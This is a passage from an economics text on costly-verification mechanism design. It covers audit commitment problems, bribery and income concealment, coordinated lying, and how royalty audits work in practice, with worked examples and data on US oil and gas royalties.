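The government's mix of cash and discounted flats depends on the cost of an audit. When audits are cheap, it helps the poor mainly with cash, which doesn't affect who gets a flat. But cash appeals to every rich household, so it takes many audits to keep the rich from claiming to be poor. A discount on a flat tempts only those who want a flat, so it needs fewer audits. As audits become more expensive, the government therefore relies more on discounts, and eventually it treats rich and poor alike and stops auditing.

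Li shows that the government can run this scheme without asking households how much they value a flat. Households report only their budgets, receive their grants and decide whether to enter the lottery. Winners may resell their flats, but they pay a sales tax that is higher if they reported a low budget. Without the tax, households with little use for a flat would enter just to sell it, and poor households would gain the most because they pay the least to enter.

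Singapore's public housing has a similar feature. *Mechanism Design with Financially Constrained Agents and Costly Verification* (Li 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people who bought a resale flat with a housing grant had to wait five to seven years before selling it. Buyers without a grant had to wait at most five years, and some didn't have to wait at all.

The earlier version also finds that the difference between the help that poor and rich households get is largest when the supply of flats is moderate. When there are few flats, the government earns too little from sales to pay for much help or many checks, and when there are many, prices are low enough that poor households need less help.

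In the example, perfect information about budgets could add at most 0.019 per household to what cash and a lottery achieve without checks, a gain of about 6 per cent. An inspection programme that costs more than 0.019 per household therefore can't be worthwhile.

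## How audit plans fail

In theory, an audit plan works if the principal audits as often as she promised, the auditor finds everything there is to find, and people tell the truth when they lose nothing by doing so. In practice, the principal may skip the audits, the other side may hide its income or bribe the auditor, and large groups may settle into lying together.

### The audit nobody wants to pay for

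In the earlier example, the buyer values a good at $100 or $60 with equal chance. He pays $60 if he claims the low value and $100 if he claims the high one. An audit costs the seller $10, and a buyer caught lying pays an $80 fine. If the seller can commit to auditing half of the low claims, the buyer reports honestly and she earns $77.50 on average.

Suppose the seller can commit to the prices and the fine but not to the audits. Like the government buyer in West's model of contractors, she has no reason to check claims she expects to be honest. For the same reason, *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) requires a regulator's audits to be enforceable commitments. If the seller never audits, all buyers claim the low value. But then half of the low claims are false and an audit brings in 40 on average, so the seller wants to audit every claim.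 That makes buyers honest again.

In the stable outcome, high-value buyers lie one time in seven, so one low claim in eight is false. An audit then brings in an average fine of 10, which just covers its cost, so the seller is willing to audit half of the low claims. Compared with the outcome under commitment, she earns slightly less, at 77.1, and audits 28.6 per cent of all buyers instead of 25 per cent.

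The loss is small here because the seller keeps the whole fine. If a court or the treasury takes part of it, more buyers must lie before her audits pay for themselves.

| Seller's share of the fine of 80 | Profit with commitment | High-value buyers who lie | Profit without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 77.5 | 14% | 77.1 |
| 40 | 77.5 | 33% | 73.3 |
| 30 | 77.5 | 50% | 70.0 |
| 20 or less | 77.5 | all | 60.0 |

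The audits in the last row are useless. Audits may also be useless when the principal can punish a liar only by refusing the good. The agency in the earlier grant example would pay 0.08 for a check that never changes who gets the grant when applicants are honest.

Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, derives the best contract for a principal who cannot commit to an audit plan and buys from a producer with high or low costs. The producer keeps no rent in either case, and the principal audits more often than she would with commitment. She trades efficiency against the amount of lying she must tolerate, rather than against rent. She also orders more from a high-cost producer than she would if she knew its costs. A likely reason is that a larger order increases the overpayment she can recover from a liar, so auditing is worthwhile even when fewer producers lie.

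The sign of this failure is that audits keep finding some lies and the fines roughly pay for the audits. When a committed plan works, audits find no lies and bring in no fines, so they can look like a waste to whoever sets the budget.

### Ways to make the promise believable

The principal can give the decision to someone who has different reasons to audit. In *Delegation as Commitment* (1989), Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee study a government that audits income tax returns. The government can do as well as it would with full commitment by handing audit policy to a manager, even if the manager's pay depends only on publicly visible totals. It does worse if it keeps the authority and commits itself directly to the same totals. In the example above, an audit office that loses any money it doesn't spend would keep checking honest claims, because skipping a check saves the office nothing.

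Another approach is to take some of the randomization away from the principal. In *Mitigating Non-Contractibility with Interim Randomization*, Strausz makes the contract depend on a random signal that the parties see partway through. *Mediated audits* uses a mediator who picks the contract at random. It also points out that the revelation principle doesn't apply in its usual form when the principal can't commit. She reacts to what she learns from a report, so she may do better with a menu from which the agent sometimes chooses at random.

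Prices also affect a purchaser's temptation to audit. *Manipulation and auditing of public sector contracts* models providers that can inflate the activity for which a public purchaser pays them. If the purchaser can't commit to an audit policy in advance, it audits more when a provider reports more activity. The provider can reduce this auditing by lowering its activity, which leads it to cut service quality as well as manipulation. The purchaser can offset the loss of quality with a higher price, or set a lower price to commit itself to fewer audits.

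*Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025) shows that cheaper audits can backfire when a principal relies on reputation to keep a party honest over repeated dealings. An administrator funds an agency that may be committed to doing its job or may do it only when that serves its interests. The administrator relaxes its monitoring once it thinks the agency is committed with probability 1 − c/b, where c is the audit cost and b is the benefit it weighs against that cost. If audits become cheaper, this threshold rises, so a clean inspection has to be stronger evidence of commitment, which is possible only if uncommitted agencies do the job less often.

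Suppose the administrator initially thinks both kinds are equally likely. Under the paper's formula, an uncommitted agency does its job 25 per cent of the time if an audit costs a fifth of b, but only 11 per cent of the time if it costs a tenth. The administrator still gains from the lower cost, because it spends less on audits and is less likely to go on funding an agency that diverts the money. But anyone who judged the cheaper audits by compliance alone would think they had failed.

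### Which promises matter most

Ahmadzadeh separates the promise to inspect from the promise about what happens afterwards. In the model, a regulator sets a limit on a firm's emissions. The firm's type θ is the strictest limit under which it will operate, so a clean firm has a low θ. Every firm wants a limit looser than θ, while the regulator wants to set exactly θ. She can pay to learn θ, and the firm can shut down or move away if it dislikes the limit, in which case both sides get nothing. Neither side pays the other, so the lessons for auctions are indirect.

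With full commitment, the regulator gives the cleanest firms the same limit without inspecting them, randomly inspects those in the middle, and shuts out the dirtiest. If an inspection confirms a middle firm's report, she gives that firm a looser limit than it would get without an inspection. Only truthful firms receive this reward, as with Border and Sobel's rebates.

This plan requires the regulator to commit to both inspections and limits. If she can commit only to limits, she will inspect at random only when she does equally well by inspecting and by not inspecting. She could then inspect every time at no loss, which would leave firms less to gain from lying. If she can commit only to inspections, the reward disappears, because she sets the limit at θ once she knows θ. In both cases, her best plan uses no random inspections.

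A numerical example, calculated from the model rather than taken from the paper, shows how a promise about limits can replace a promise to inspect. Types θ are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A firm that operates is worth 1.05 − θ to the regulator, minus the square of the amount by which its limit exceeds θ. An inspection costs 0.25.

The best plan without random inspections sets a limit of 0.5 for firms that don't ask for more. The regulator inspects firms that need a limit between 0.5 and 0.8 and gives each exactly what it needs. Dirtier firms, which need more than 0.8, stay out because none is worth the cost of an inspection.

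Once a firm has reported that it is between 0.5 and 0.8, however, the regulator would rather not inspect it. Inspecting gives her 0.15 on average, while setting a limit of 0.8 for the whole group without inspecting gives her 0.37. Clean firms would then claim to be in this group to get the looser limit, and the plan would fail.

Under Ahmadzadeh's remedy, the regulator commits in advance to a harsh default. A firm that asks for an inspection and doesn't get one faces a limit so strict that it will refuse to operate. The regulator now earns nothing if she skips the inspection, instead of 0.37, so she prefers to inspect and earn 0.15, and she never has to impose the limit.

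| What the regulator can commit to | Her best plan in the example | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and inspections | Random inspections with rewards | above 0.403 |
| Limits only | Limit of 0.5, certain inspections from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.403 |
| Inspections only | The same | 0.403 |
| Neither | One limit of 0.64, no inspections | 0.380 |

Committing only to inspections can be worse than committing only to limits, although it isn't here. The firms the regulator shuts out send the same message as the cleanest ones. If she shuts out many firms, she is tempted to loosen the common limit to bring some in. To avoid this, she has to inspect some firms that aren't worth the cost of inspecting, so that only the very dirtiest remain outside.

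Ahmadzadeh gives a real example of each kind of partial commitment. The US Environmental Protection Agency enforces emission standards that are fixed in law, but its budget depends each year on Congress, so it can't promise to audit a given share of firms. In the first phase of the European Union's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, independent auditors had to verify emissions, but governments gave in to industry and handed out so many allowances that the carbon price fell almost to zero.

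If every firm is worth more to the regulator than an inspection costs, she only has to commit to inspecting any firm that asks to be inspected. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, find a similar rule for a principal whose agent always prefers too high an action. If audits are cheap enough, the agent may choose any action up to a threshold, or request an audit and get the efficient action if the threshold is too low. An agent who asked for an audit will notice if it doesn't happen, but it is hard to tell whether an agency is checking the 10 per cent of files it promised to check.

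These plans also rely on inspections that always work. Ahmadzadeh contrasts them with a 1989 model by Jeffrey Banks in which an inspection sometimes reveals nothing. Agents who should accept the common limit then gamble that an inspection will fail, until the principal can learn nothing from anyone's message.

A seller who collects royalties can copy the harsh default, although this is an inference from Ball and Pekkarinen's payment rules and not a result in either paper. In the licence example with an audit cost of $0.1 million, the seller audits every firm that takes the royalty contract. Such a firm has an income of at least $0.267 million and owes at least $0.133 million. If the contract let the seller collect the royalty only after an audit, every audit would bring in more than it cost, even if all firms were honest. She would not need to promise to audit, and the firms would pay the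 same totals as before.

### Hidden income and bribed auditors

An audit may fail to uncover the truth because the agent has spent resources to hide it. Petteri Palonen and Teemu Pekkarinen study this problem in *Avoidance, Auditing, and Optimal Contracts* (2026). Pekkarinen (2023) describes the results of an earlier version in *Tutkimuksia hinnoittelusta epäsymmetrisen informaation vallitessa*. The agent can lower the chance that the principal verifies the truth, for example by falsifying its accounts or emission measurements. The principal responds by charging less on average and selling less often. If sales fall enough, the ability to hide income hurts the agent as well.

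Suppose a firm that bids for the licence can pay 0.2 (in millions of dollars) for false books that show no income when audited. Under the 50 per cent royalty, a firm that earns 1.0 owes 0.5, so it saves 0.3 by cheating. To prevent this, the seller could cut the royalty to one sixth, so that even a firm that earns 1.2 would owe only 0.2. But the royalties would then no longer justify audits that cost 0.1 each. She could instead keep the rate at 50 per cent and cap the bill at 0.2, but nearly every buyer would then owe the full 0.2, so the royalty would work almost like a cash price.

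The seller's revenue falls from 0.413 back to about 0.36. Firms with types between 0.467 and 0.6, which could afford the licence only because of the royalty, mostly lose the chance to buy it. They would be better off if they could prove their books were honest.

Pekkarinen applies the model to the sale of mining rights. A tax on profits gives the mining company a reason to conceal them, and if they are easy to conceal, the state may have to lower the tax and monitor less. It can tax something harder to hide, such as the amount of ore extracted. It may also do better by selling to a company that can't dodge the tax, even at a lower price. Comparing ore shipments with profits helps detect concealment, since a company that ships more ore each year while its audited profits shrink is probably hiding something.

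Raising the royalty rate makes hiding income more attractive, but models of tax evasion differ on whether higher tax rates increase cheating. In the standard model, a higher rate can make taxpayers more honest, because the fine rises with the tax they evade and they take fewer risks as they get poorer. In the model in *Tax avoidance and optimal income tax enforcement* (Gamannossi degl'Innocenti and Rablen, 2017), where taxpayers can also lower their bills through avoidance, higher marginal rates strengthen the incentive not to comply.

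Choosing how often to audit is harder when the agent can respond to the timing. In *Audit Evasion* (2024), a problem arises inside an organisation at a random moment, and only the agent sees it. The principal can pay for audits, but the agent can work to make them less effective. The principal's best audit schedule changes over time and repeats in cycles.

Bribing the auditor can be cheaper than falsifying the books. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* that if an agent can compromise the auditor's independence easily enough, the auditor is useless to a principal who can't commit to audits, even when the penalties for fraud are very harsh.

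The two-value buyer example suggests why. A liar who faces a fine of 80 will offer the auditor up to 80 to keep quiet. To keep the auditor honest, the seller must pay her at least as much for reporting him, which uses up the whole fine. Raising the fine to 400 also raises the possible bribe to 400. The seller then has no reason to order an audit, and every buyer claims the low value.

Bribery does less damage when it is risky or inconvenient. If a dollar of bribe is worth only 50 cents to the auditor, a reward of 40 is enough to keep her honest, and the seller retains the other 40. A third of high-value buyers then lie and the seller earns 73.3, as in the second row of the table above. A seller who could commit to her audits would still earn 77.5, because nobody would lie and she would never have to pay the reward.

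Khalil and Lawarree's analysis supports hiring independent external auditors because they are harder for the agent to corrupt. In their analysis, collusion is costly because someone may discover it later, so repeating a few audits with a different auditor should also help. If one auditor consistently finds fewer problems than the repeat audits of the same firms do, that auditor is probably colluding.

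### When lying is safe because everyone does it

Even an honest agency with a fixed audit staff can be overwhelmed. Suppose 100 people apply for a benefit and the agency can carry out 20 audits. Half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and anyone caught claiming too much pays a penalty of 4. An applicant who qualifies for 1 gains by claiming 2 if the chance of an audit is below 25 per cent.

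If everyone is honest, the agency receives 50 high claims and audits 40 per cent of them, so nobody wants to lie. If everyone claims the high payment, it can audit only 20 per cent, and lying yields 1.2 on average, compared with 1 for honesty. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no applicant gains by being the only one to change. The agency would notice widespread lying as a surge of claims in one category without a matching change in the population.

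Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, design audits assuming that agents will settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the principal. One of their motivating cases is Supplemental Security Income, a US programme that pays monthly cash to people with countable assets below $2,000. In their model, a very large number of agents each belong to one of several categories, and higher categories receive larger payments. The principal sets an audit probability for each category an agent might claim, and an audit always reveals a lie.

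For a principal with a limited number of audits, the formula gives the number it must exceed to avoid the bad equilibrium. In the example, that number is 100 × (2 − 1)/4 = 25. With 25 audits or fewer, no audit rule can eliminate the equilibrium in which everyone claims the top payment. With 26, the agency can announce that if it receives more high claims than it should, it will use all its audits on them. Even if all 100 applicants lied, each would face a 26 per cent chance of an audit, so universal lying would no longer be an equilibrium.

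The agency then has to carry out only about 13 audits, because 50 honest high claims need no more. It still needs the other 13 in reserve. If a budget office cut them because they went unused, the bad equilibrium would return. The announcement also requires the agency to know how many high claims to expect.

If the principal can buy any number of audits at a constant price, she can fix the audit probabilities in advance, and no agent's choice depends on what the others do. The plan can then fail only if agents are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In an example with two categories, Das and colleagues use the same payments and penalty for the high category and set the audit cost at 1. The principal's payoff is 1.875 if she audits just over a quarter of high claims and everyone is honest. At exactly a quarter, low-category agents are indifferent, and if they all lie, her payoff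 is 0.25. No audit probability is exactly optimal, because she always gains by moving closer to a quarter without reaching it.

A principal who is unsure of the gain from an undetected lie should stay well above the minimum needed to deter lying. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* includes such a margin. If its regulator makes honesty better than lying by δ, lying remains unprofitable even when the regulator has underestimated the gain from an undetected lie by nearly δ.

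With many categories, the principal can't try every combination of audit probabilities. Das and colleagues show that she doesn't need to. Any fixed rule gives the most profitable lie some value. Agents whose honest payment is below that value lie, and those above it tell the truth. The search therefore takes three steps:

1. Pick the lowest category that will be honest and the category that all lower agents will falsely claim.
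2. Set the audit probabilities so that this lie is worth either just more than the honest payment of the highest lying category or just less than that of the lowest honest category. Make every other lie slightly less attractive.
3. Calculate the principal's payoff, and keep the best rule found so far.

The principal can ignore values between the two in step 2, because the payoff is linear between them. With ten categories, she then has roughly a hundred rules to compare, and the best of them comes as close to the optimum as she likes. If she doesn't know how many agents belong to each category, she can try the same rules over many rounds and gradually favour those that have done well. Her average loss compared with the best fixed rule then shrinks towards zero.

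The best rule often allows some lying. In one simulation with three categories, when most agents belong to the top one, the principal does best to let everyone claim to belong to it, because stopping the few liars would require auditing many honest people. A principal who also counts the agents' gains audits less and accepts more lies than one who counts only her own.

Das and colleagues prove that a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never hurts the principal in their model, even in the worst equilibrium. They also find that when audits have a constant price, she gains nothing by adjusting them to the reports she receives, provided that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments.

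Coordinated lying threatens a tax authority or a benefits agency more than the seller of a single licence, who audits only one winner.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, offer a remedy that needs no forecast of the claims. Students mark their own home exams, and the teacher can call some of them in for a supervised test. The teacher sets a minimum grade γ, which any student can get without a check, and checks a student who reports a higher grade t with probability (t − γ)/t. A student caught lying gets zero. A false report of any grade t above γ therefore earns γ on average, while an honest student always gets at least γ, so no student gains by lying, whatever the others do.

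With γ at 0.4 and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher checks half of the students who report 0.8 and about 23 per cent of the class overall. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can reduce both the checks and the grading errors if it also keeps honesty safe in this way, never marks an honest student down and never gives a grade below zero. Grades at the bottom are less accurate, since a student who deserves 0.1 gets 0.4.

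## What contracts and field studies show

Cardiva Medical's 2017 agreement with a medical device developer combines $100,000 upfront with a 5 per cent royalty capped at $7.5 million, much like a contract from the optimal auction.

### Where the Cardiva agreement departs from the model

The penalty is the closest match between the contract and Ball and Pekkarinen's auction. They report that Cardiva must pay any shortfall an audit uncovers and gets back anything it overpaid, and the same rule applies in their auction.

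In their auction, the seller audits every report below the cap, while Cardiva's seller can choose whether to audit. Suppose Cardiva hid sales on which it owed $100,000 and expected an audit one time in three. It would pay the $100,000 only if audited, so it would save about $67,000 on average. Something other than the penalty must keep Cardiva honest, such as the risk of a lawsuit or the accounts it prepares for investors. Cardiva planned to list its shares on the New York Stock Exchange, according to Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows new listings. A listed company that hid sales from the developer would probably have to hide them from its shareholders too.

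The cap also works differently than in the model. Cardiva reaches it only after $150 million of sales, and its sales of all products were $41 million in the year to September 2020. A yearly cap of $7.5 million would never have mattered, so the cap presumably limits the total over the life of the agreement. Even if every product had carried the royalty, Cardiva would have needed more than three and a half years at that rate to reach it. Until then the seller has a reason to check good quarters as well as bad ones, whereas in the model a single high report frees the winner from an audit. A company that is sure to reach the cap eventually also gains little from hiding sales, because doing so only delays the payment.

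The royalty rate is harder to explain. The optimal auction sets it equal to ϕ, and a ϕ of 0.05 would mean that Cardiva could enjoy 95 cents of every dollar it diverted, or that an audit uncovered its income only one time in twenty. Neither is likely for a company that sends an invoice for each sale. Cardiva pays on sales, while ϕ applies to income after costs, which explains part of the gap. If a product earns 20 cents of profit per dollar of sales, a 5 per cent royalty takes a quarter of the profit. The parties may also have kept the rate low so that Cardiva would still want to promote the products, an incentive that Ball and Pekkarinen's model includes only through ϕ.

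One agreement isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it shows the contract the buyer signed but not the alternatives the seller would have accepted. A large set of similar licences would be more informative, since it could show whether licensees abroad, whose books cost more to check, have lower caps.

### Oil and gas from federal land

The US government combines an auction, a royalty and audits when it leases land for oil and gas. Companies bid cash for a lease, and a winner that finds oil or gas pays the government a share of what it sells. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue, part of the Department of the Interior, collects and audits the royalties.

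Royalty rates were generally 12.5 per cent on federal onshore leases until 2022 and between 12.5 and 18.75 per cent on offshore leases, according to *Federal Oil and Gas Royalties* (2024) by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 raised the rate on new onshore leases to 16.67 per cent, and a budget law of July 2025 returned the minimum to 12.5 per cent. That law also set a range of 12.5 to 16.67 per cent for the offshore lease sales it required.

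The royalty has no cap. A company multiplies the volume it sold by the price and the royalty rate, then subtracts allowed costs of transport and processing. From 2012 to 2022, companies paid $74 billion in royalties on sales of about $600 billion, or 12.3 per cent. Because the law fixes the rate and companies compete by bidding cash, the arrangement resembles the optimal auction with free audits, in which the winner pays an uncapped royalty on everything he earns.

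Estimates based on royalties alone overstate how much a higher royalty rate brings in. Hanna (2025), in testimony for the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, estimated that higher rates over the past decade would have brought in about $6.0 billion a year, $1.5 billion more than companies paid. That increase of one third matches the rise in the rate from 12.5 to 16.67 per cent, so Hanna seems to have assumed that companies would have produced just as much. Bidders who expect a higher royalty also offer less cash. In the earlier licence example with one buyer and free audits, the same rate rise increases the seller's total revenue by only about 2 per cent, from $0.384 million to $0.393 million. The drop in cash bids may be smaller for oil leases, since a company that already bids the minimum can't bid less.

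The Permian Basin study by Bhattacharya, Ordin and Roberts models how cash bids, royalties and drilling affect one another. It doesn't model false reports or audit costs, so it can't show what auditing royalties is worth.

### How the government checks royalties

Two companies often report on the same oil. The operator reports how much the wells produced, and the company that owes the royalty reports how much it sold. The royalty office's cheapest check, which it calls data mining, mostly compares these two figures. A compliance review goes further and tests whether the volume, price, deductions and royalty rate look right. In an audit, the office compares the company's figures with outside documents such as sales contracts and pipeline receipts.

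The table combines the number of checks in 2025, from the Department of the Interior's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), with GAO's figures on what earlier checks recovered. The 2025 numbers include leases on Native American land and work by states and tribes, while the recoveries are mainly from federal leases.

| Type of check | Completed in 2025 | Share that recovered royalties, 2012–2022 | Median recovery | Average recovery |
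|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining | 949 | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
| Compliance review | 600 | 36% | $2,935 | $115,746 |
| Audit | 76 | 57% | $48,789 | $466,628 |

About 1,340 companies pay royalties, and the office and its partners closed one audit in 2025 for every 18 of them. A few audits can still cover a lot of money, because the ten largest payers accounted for about 43 per cent of royalties from 2012 to 2022.

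Audits and reviews recovered about $600 million over those eleven years, or 0.8 per cent of the royalties. Data mining added tens of millions of dollars a year. Annual recoveries from audits and reviews fell from $100 million in 2012 to about $24 million in 2022, while the number of audits fell from 136 to 51.

Companies may have become more honest, or the office may have checked them less carefully. To tell which, the office would need to know how much companies underpay in total. It last estimated that total for 2010 and 2011, at about $100 million in both years. GAO tried to update the estimate but found the office's data too poor.

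Companies also correct their own reports, on balance downwards. GAO's *Oil and Gas Royalties* (2025) finds that revisions reduced royalties for 2014 to 2024 from about $96 billion to $93 billion. The net reduction of $2.7 billion is more than four times what audits and reviews recovered from 2012 to 2022.

Many revisions may be honest. A company might first deduct $2 a barrel for transport and later find documents that support $3. But it doesn't have to submit those documents with the revision. The office usually starts an audit about three years after the original report and aims to finish within 18 months. A company can revise a report for up to six years, and the office has seven years to demand unpaid royalties, so a revision late in the sixth year leaves the office about a year to check it.

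Ball and Pekkarinen's auction has no revisions. A contract that allows them should bar them well before the seller's right to audit expires. In 2011, the royalty office asked Congress for a three-year limit on revisions, but Congress had not changed the law by August 2025.

### A rule that audits must pay for themselves

Under a 1996 law, the office must not carry out an audit if it and the state concerned expect the audit to cost more than it recovers. Audits in the optimal auction recover nothing because they keep every winner honest, so the law would require the office to stop an audit programme that worked this well.

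The law pushes the office towards the outcome without commitment, in which just enough people lie for the money recovered to cover the cost of the audits. In the data, 57 per cent of audits recovered money, which fits this pattern, although the office also picks cases where it expects to find something.

The office's budget gives a rough idea of what an audit costs. In *ONRR Budget*, Cantor (2024), then the office's director, asked Congress for about $176 million for 2025, $8 million more than the office had in 2024. It had 570 employees in January 2024, so it was spending roughly $295,000 per employee, including computer systems. At that rate, the median audit recovered as much as the office spends on one employee in two months, and the average audit recovered as much as it spends on one in 19 months. A few very large recoveries therefore pay for many audits that bring in little.

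Like the Environmental Protection Agency, the office depends on yearly budgets, so it can't promise a given number of audits. Its 2027 budget request is $134.1 million, 24 per cent below its 2025 request. Its staff had dropped to about 337 by July 2025, according to the Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *ONRR Needs To Consistently Enforce Compliance and Timely Revenue Collection* (2026).

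Penalties on top of the unpaid royalty could make up for rare audits. From 2012 to 2022, the office applied some kind of check to about 45 per cent of producing federal leases. If a company thought it had a 45 per cent chance of getting caught, hiding royalties would be profitable on average unless it had to pay at least $2.22 for every hidden dollar when caught. That amount is the dollar it owed plus a fine of $1.22.

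In practice the office collects much less. From 2021 to 2023, its enforcement unit received 339 cases of violations that it classed as impossible to correct afterwards, and penalised 43 of them an average of about $572,000 each. The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General examined nine penalty cases and found that the office had collected 17 per cent of the penalties assessed. The office's total collections in those years suggest a higher share, about a third. At those rates, it collected roughly $12,000 to $24,000 per case, averaged over all 339. The office's staff also took an average of 1,327 days to refer a case for enforcement, and by then some companies had changed hands or could no longer pay.

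### What happens when audits become more likely

The oil data can't show how companies would behave with more audits or none, because the office chooses whom to audit. Experiments can show how behavior changes with the amount of auditing, at least for taxpayers and public officials.

Henrik Kleven and colleagues describe a field experiment with the Danish tax authority in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The next year it wrote to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50 per cent chance of an audit.

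The first round of audits showed that people hid almost none of the income that an employer or bank had reported to the tax authority, but a substantial part of the income that only they reported. Past audits and warning letters led people to declare more of this self-reported income, but had no effect on how much they declared of the income that someone else had reported.

Costly state verification would predict this, because the threat of an audit matters only where the authority can't already see the income. The result also suggests that, before paying for audits, a seller should look for outsiders who see the winner's sales. The royalty office does this cheaply when it compares the operator's volumes with those of the company that owes the royalty.

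Kleven and colleagues also found that higher marginal tax rates increased evasion of self-reported income, but only slightly. A modest rise in a royalty might likewise cause little extra underreporting. However, the Danish taxpayers were individuals, and a company with accountants and foreign subsidiaries has more ways to hide money.

Brazil's federal government uses a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig studied an experiment that raised the yearly audit risk of a random group of municipalities by about 20 percentage points. Those municipalities then had fewer irregularities in their purchasing. But their health services did not improve, and neither did their compliance with the rules of a national cash-transfer programme. Perhaps auditors find it easier to prove that an official broke a tender rule than that a clinic gave poor care.

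Audits can also change which contracts officials choose. Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz studied public purchasing in Chile, where the national audit agency scored public bodies and used the scores to decide which to audit. They compared bodies that scored just above and just below a cutoff, and so should be similar in other ways. After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions and bought more through direct contracts, for which an official picks the supplier. Chilean auctions must follow more rules than direct contracts, so auditors find more to question in them.

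An official who sells licences may react in the same way. If auditors examine royalty contracts more closely than cash sales, the official has a reason to sell for cash even when a royalty would earn the government more. Ball and Pekkarinen's seller wants to maximize revenue and doesn't worry about being audited.

### What a test of the auction would need

The three studies compare people who face different audit risks under the same payment rules. They show that audits change what people report and how they behave, though not always for the better. They don't establish whether the optimal auction earns more than a cash auction after audit costs, because much of the optimal auction's gain comes from who buys and how much they pay upfront.

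To measure how payment and audit rules affect her net revenue, a seller would have to assign the rules at random before anyone bids. She would then add up the upfront payments and royalties over the life of each contract and subtract the cost of audits. If she assigned the audits only after the sale, all the bidders would have bid with the same expectations about audits, so she couldn't measure how the audit rules affect bids.

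Such an experiment would have to be large. In the earlier licence example with one buyer, the two-contract menu earned about 15 per cent more on average than the best cash price. Because revenue varies a lot between buyers, the seller would need about 445 sales under each design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Few patent owners sell that many similar licences. The federal government might be able to run such an experiment, since it had about 34,400 onshore oil and gas leases at the end of its 2023 fiscal year.

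A cheaper approach is to estimate the bidders' types from past bids, as Kong, Perrigne and Vuong did for Louisiana, and then calculate what other designs would have earned. For audited designs, the calculation also requires values for the audit cost c and the penalty sensitivity ϕ.

### Measuring the audit cost

The relevant cost is what one more audit would add to spending. The budget per employee is a poor substitute because it includes computer systems and staff who only process payments. A seller needs the hours and outside fees for each audit, including those that found nothing, and details about the company that might affect the cost, such as where it keeps its books.

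She should also count what the audit costs the company. Ball and Pekkarinen note that it doesn't matter who formally pays for an audit as long as everyone knows the cost, because the other payments can shift that cost from one side to the other. A bidder who expects to spend $50,000 on helping the auditors will offer $50,000 less for the asset.

The royalty rate determines how much income an audit must reveal to recover its cost. A $300,000 audit must secure royalties on $2.4 million of income that the company would otherwise have hidden if the rate is 12.5 per cent, or on $6 million of such sales at Cardiva's 5 per cent.

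The seller has to audit some companies at random to estimate how much income audits secure. The royalty office's staff told GAO that companies outside the high-risk groups do not fear an audit if the office audits only those groups. Yet the last audit the office labelled random was in 2011 and covered royalties from 2003. The office's records are also hard to use. GAO could match to actual royalty payments only about 22 per cent of the recovered money recorded in the older database, and about 60 per cent of that recorded in its replacement.

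Even random audits would reveal only how much income companies still hide under the current rules. The seller would also have to vary the chance of an audit, as in Denmark, to learn how much income companies report only because they fear being audited.

### Measuring the penalty limit

How to measure ϕ depends on what limits the penalty. If the limit is that audits sometimes miss income, the seller can have a second team repeat a random sample of audits. Suppose the second team finds hidden income at 50 companies, and the first team had found it at 40 of them. The first team's estimated success rate is then about 80 per cent. This estimate is probably too high, because a company that hides its income well enough may fool both teams and so not be counted.

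If the winner's ability to divert money is what limits the royalty rate, the seller needs to see how reports change with the rate. In the model, diversion starts all at once when the rate passes ϕ. In real data the change would be more gradual, because companies differ in how easily they can divert money.

The royalty rate changes of 2022 and 2025 could provide such data. Some companies will produce oil from neighbouring leases with royalty rates of 12.5 and 16.67 per cent, depending on when the government sold them. A researcher could check whether, relative to pipeline receipts, the same company reports lower prices or larger deductions on the lease with the higher rate. The comparison should be per barrel sold, because a higher royalty can also discourage drilling. It should also account for companies knowing the rate when they chose which leases to bid for.

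If reports were equally accurate at both rates, ϕ would be at least one sixth for those companies. The data couldn't show whether ϕ was closer to 0.2 or 0.9, because no company in the comparison would have faced a royalty high enough to make diversion worthwhile.
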